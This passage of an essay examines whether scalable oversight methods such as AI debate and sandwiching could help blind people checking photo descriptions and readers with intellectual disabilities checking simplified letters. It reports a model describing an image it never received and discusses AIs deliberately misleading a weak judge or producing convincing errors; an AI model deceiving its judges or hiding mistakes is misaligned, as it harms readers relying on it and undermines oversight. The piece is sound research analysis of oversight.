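A quotation works as evidence because software can match it exactly with the source and the judge can read it. A statement about what a picture shows has neither advantage. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* removed the images from its test and put the same questions to GPT-6 Astra. One question asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what visible evidence supported the answer. The model described torn-away banks, exposed roots and broken logs in a picture it had never received, and its answer happened to match. Two debaters could both offer evidence like this, and a blind judge would find it believable.

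In the image debates that Irving and colleagues describe, a debater can reveal a misleading pixel but can't lie about its colour. The researchers argue that debate works only if debaters cannot lie about what they reveal, and that nobody can usefully debate a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. Ordinary software could read a pixel's colour aloud to a blind judge, but knowing that a pixel is white won't settle an argument about a dose.

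Larger pieces of evidence might help. These suggestions are inferences from how quotations work, and nobody seems to have tried them in a debate with blind judges.

| Evidence | What it could settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The disputed part of the label, read by separate text-recognition software | A word or number | Glare or blur can mislead both systems |
| A barcode that leads to the manufacturer's record | The product and its strength | No use for an expiry date, or if the barcode is out of frame |
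| The disputed part of the photo, sent to a sighted volunteer | Almost any single detail | Someone has to be available |
| A new photo from another angle | Text hidden by glare | The reader must have the object |

The volunteer is the best of these options for a medicine label. They would see only a small strip of the photo, which protects some of the reader's privacy, and could answer in seconds.

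Debate could also help with omissions. If one AI claims that the box has no warning about ulcers, it can't point to anything that proves this, but an opponent can refute the claim by pointing to the warning. An AI with a reason to look for omissions may find facts that a describer left out. But it can't find a warning on the back of the box if the photo shows only the front.

The reader can make mistakes as well. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose a text-recognition check confirms a wrong dose 5% of the time, and a blind user selects the wrong part of the label 10% of the time. A wrong dose could then get through up to 15% of the time. Perfect text recognition would only lower this limit to 10%, so the developer should first make the selection easier.

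### Debate for a reader with an intellectual disability

Khan and colleagues allowed up to 900 words per debate. The judge had to follow two sides, remember who had said what and discount any claim the other side had refuted. For many people with intellectual disabilities, a debate like that about a benefits letter would be harder to follow than the letter itself. An AI could simplify the debate, but it might again drop the exception for people in hospital.

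*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a more promising starting point. Instead of trying to win, the AIs work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. Suppose one AI says that everyone must return the benefits form by 14 March, and another says that some people have longer. They could trace the disagreement to one sentence in the original. The reader would then get a short message like the one a comparison tool might give, but with a question in it:

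> Will you be in hospital on 14 March? If yes, please phone the benefits office.

The reader now says where they will be on 14 March, a fact that neither AI has, instead of judging an argument. The office decides what the rule means. The quoted sentence from the original could go to the benefits officer or a support worker, who can use it.

No study seems to have tested debates or their results with readers who have intellectual disabilities, so it is unknown whether this would work. A first test could give some people the simplified letter alone and others the letter with the message, and ask both groups what they would do if they were in hospital. The test should include letters with no exception, because a message that led everyone to phone, whatever their letter said, would be another form of general distrust.

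### Where the comparison holds

Khan and colleagues list it as a limitation that their debaters were stronger than the judges only in access to information, since future AI may also reason better than people do. When a blind person hears a plausible description of a photo, the gap is in fact only one of access to information. Hidden-passage experiments therefore seem to be better evidence about blind people's use of description apps than about the superhuman AI they were meant to imitate.

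The comparison is less exact for readers with intellectual disabilities, who may lack both the use of the source and some of the skills a judge needs. Their situation is closer to the problem Bowman and colleagues had in mind, but it is also the one with the least evidence that the methods would work.

### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference is how easily people can get the correct answer. Researchers had to hide the stories from the judges to create a gap in knowledge, while a blind person can sometimes close such a gap in a minute by asking a neighbour to read the medicine box. An 88% success rate would be excellent for supervising an AI that nobody understood, but it is poor for reading a medicine label when the neighbour would nearly always be right. A benefits officer takes longer to check a letter, but the office can have each letter checked once for everyone who receives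 it.

Scalable oversight methods are probably most useful here for deciding when to ask a person. A critique is useful if it makes someone doubt the dose and phone a pharmacist, even if the reader never learns which AI was right. Such a tool would still often be needed, because a helper isn't always available or welcome.

Most errors in descriptions and simplifications also come from ordinary causes, such as glare on a medicine box, rather than from an AI trying to mislead. Debate is meant to work even against an AI that is trying to mislead the judge, but a second photo is a better remedy for glare than an argument. Assigning an AI to defend the wrong dose would even introduce persuasive deception that wasn't there before. Bowman and colleagues see this feature of debate as an advantage in experiments because it makes the test harder and more realistic, but it is a needless risk for someone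 about to take the medicine. A critic that is free to agree, like the one Elasky and colleagues used, avoids that risk.

A tool that catches accidental misreadings may give AI safety researchers little insight into catching an AI that hides its mistakes on purpose. The comparison is closer for models trained on ratings from readers who can't check the output, because such training can favour convincing errors.

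The third difference is the reader's role. In sandwiching, the non-expert stands in for a future supervisor, and the experiment is useful even if they fail. A blind person who photographs a tin, however, wants to know what is in it so they can make dinner. A 900-word debate takes five minutes to hear at 180 words a minute, and although many screen-reader users listen faster, few would want to spend the time to identify a tin. They are entitled to accept the risk of a wrong description, or to prefer a human helper even when the AI is just as accurate.

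### The objection to using disabled people as a test bed

An experiment like the one above sets blind people up to fail and measures their mistakes so that AI companies can learn to supervise future systems. Participants would spend hours on descriptions that the researchers know are wrong, while the sighted annotators withheld the answers. The companies might gain far more than the participants, who might receive only a small fee. Calling someone a "weak supervisor" because they can't see a photo is also insulting, and wrong about what they can do. This objection is based on the experiment's design, not on a study of how participants felt about such work.

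The reply is that blind people already face these errors every day, and the same experiment could show which tools help them. Research can also start from the reader's needs, as Kim and colleagues' study of 3D models did. They asked throughout what a description needs to contain for a blind person to use it. The first author is a blind engineer who already used spoken descriptions to make 3D models. In a pilot, 12 sighted people described models to him while he copied the models in clay, out of their sight. He and his colleagues then used what they learned from these descriptions to write the scripts for the main study.

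The reply is convincing only if a sandwiching study meets similar standards. Blind people should help choose the tasks and lead the work. In a study of simplified letters, people with intellectual disabilities should have the same role, with consent forms they can understand. Participants should know in advance that some objections will be fake, and be told afterwards which claims were wrong. The study should also include the call to a sighted helper, because a blind person would want to know if a one-minute call beat all the AI oversight methods. Researchers who only wanted to rank those methods could leave the call out.
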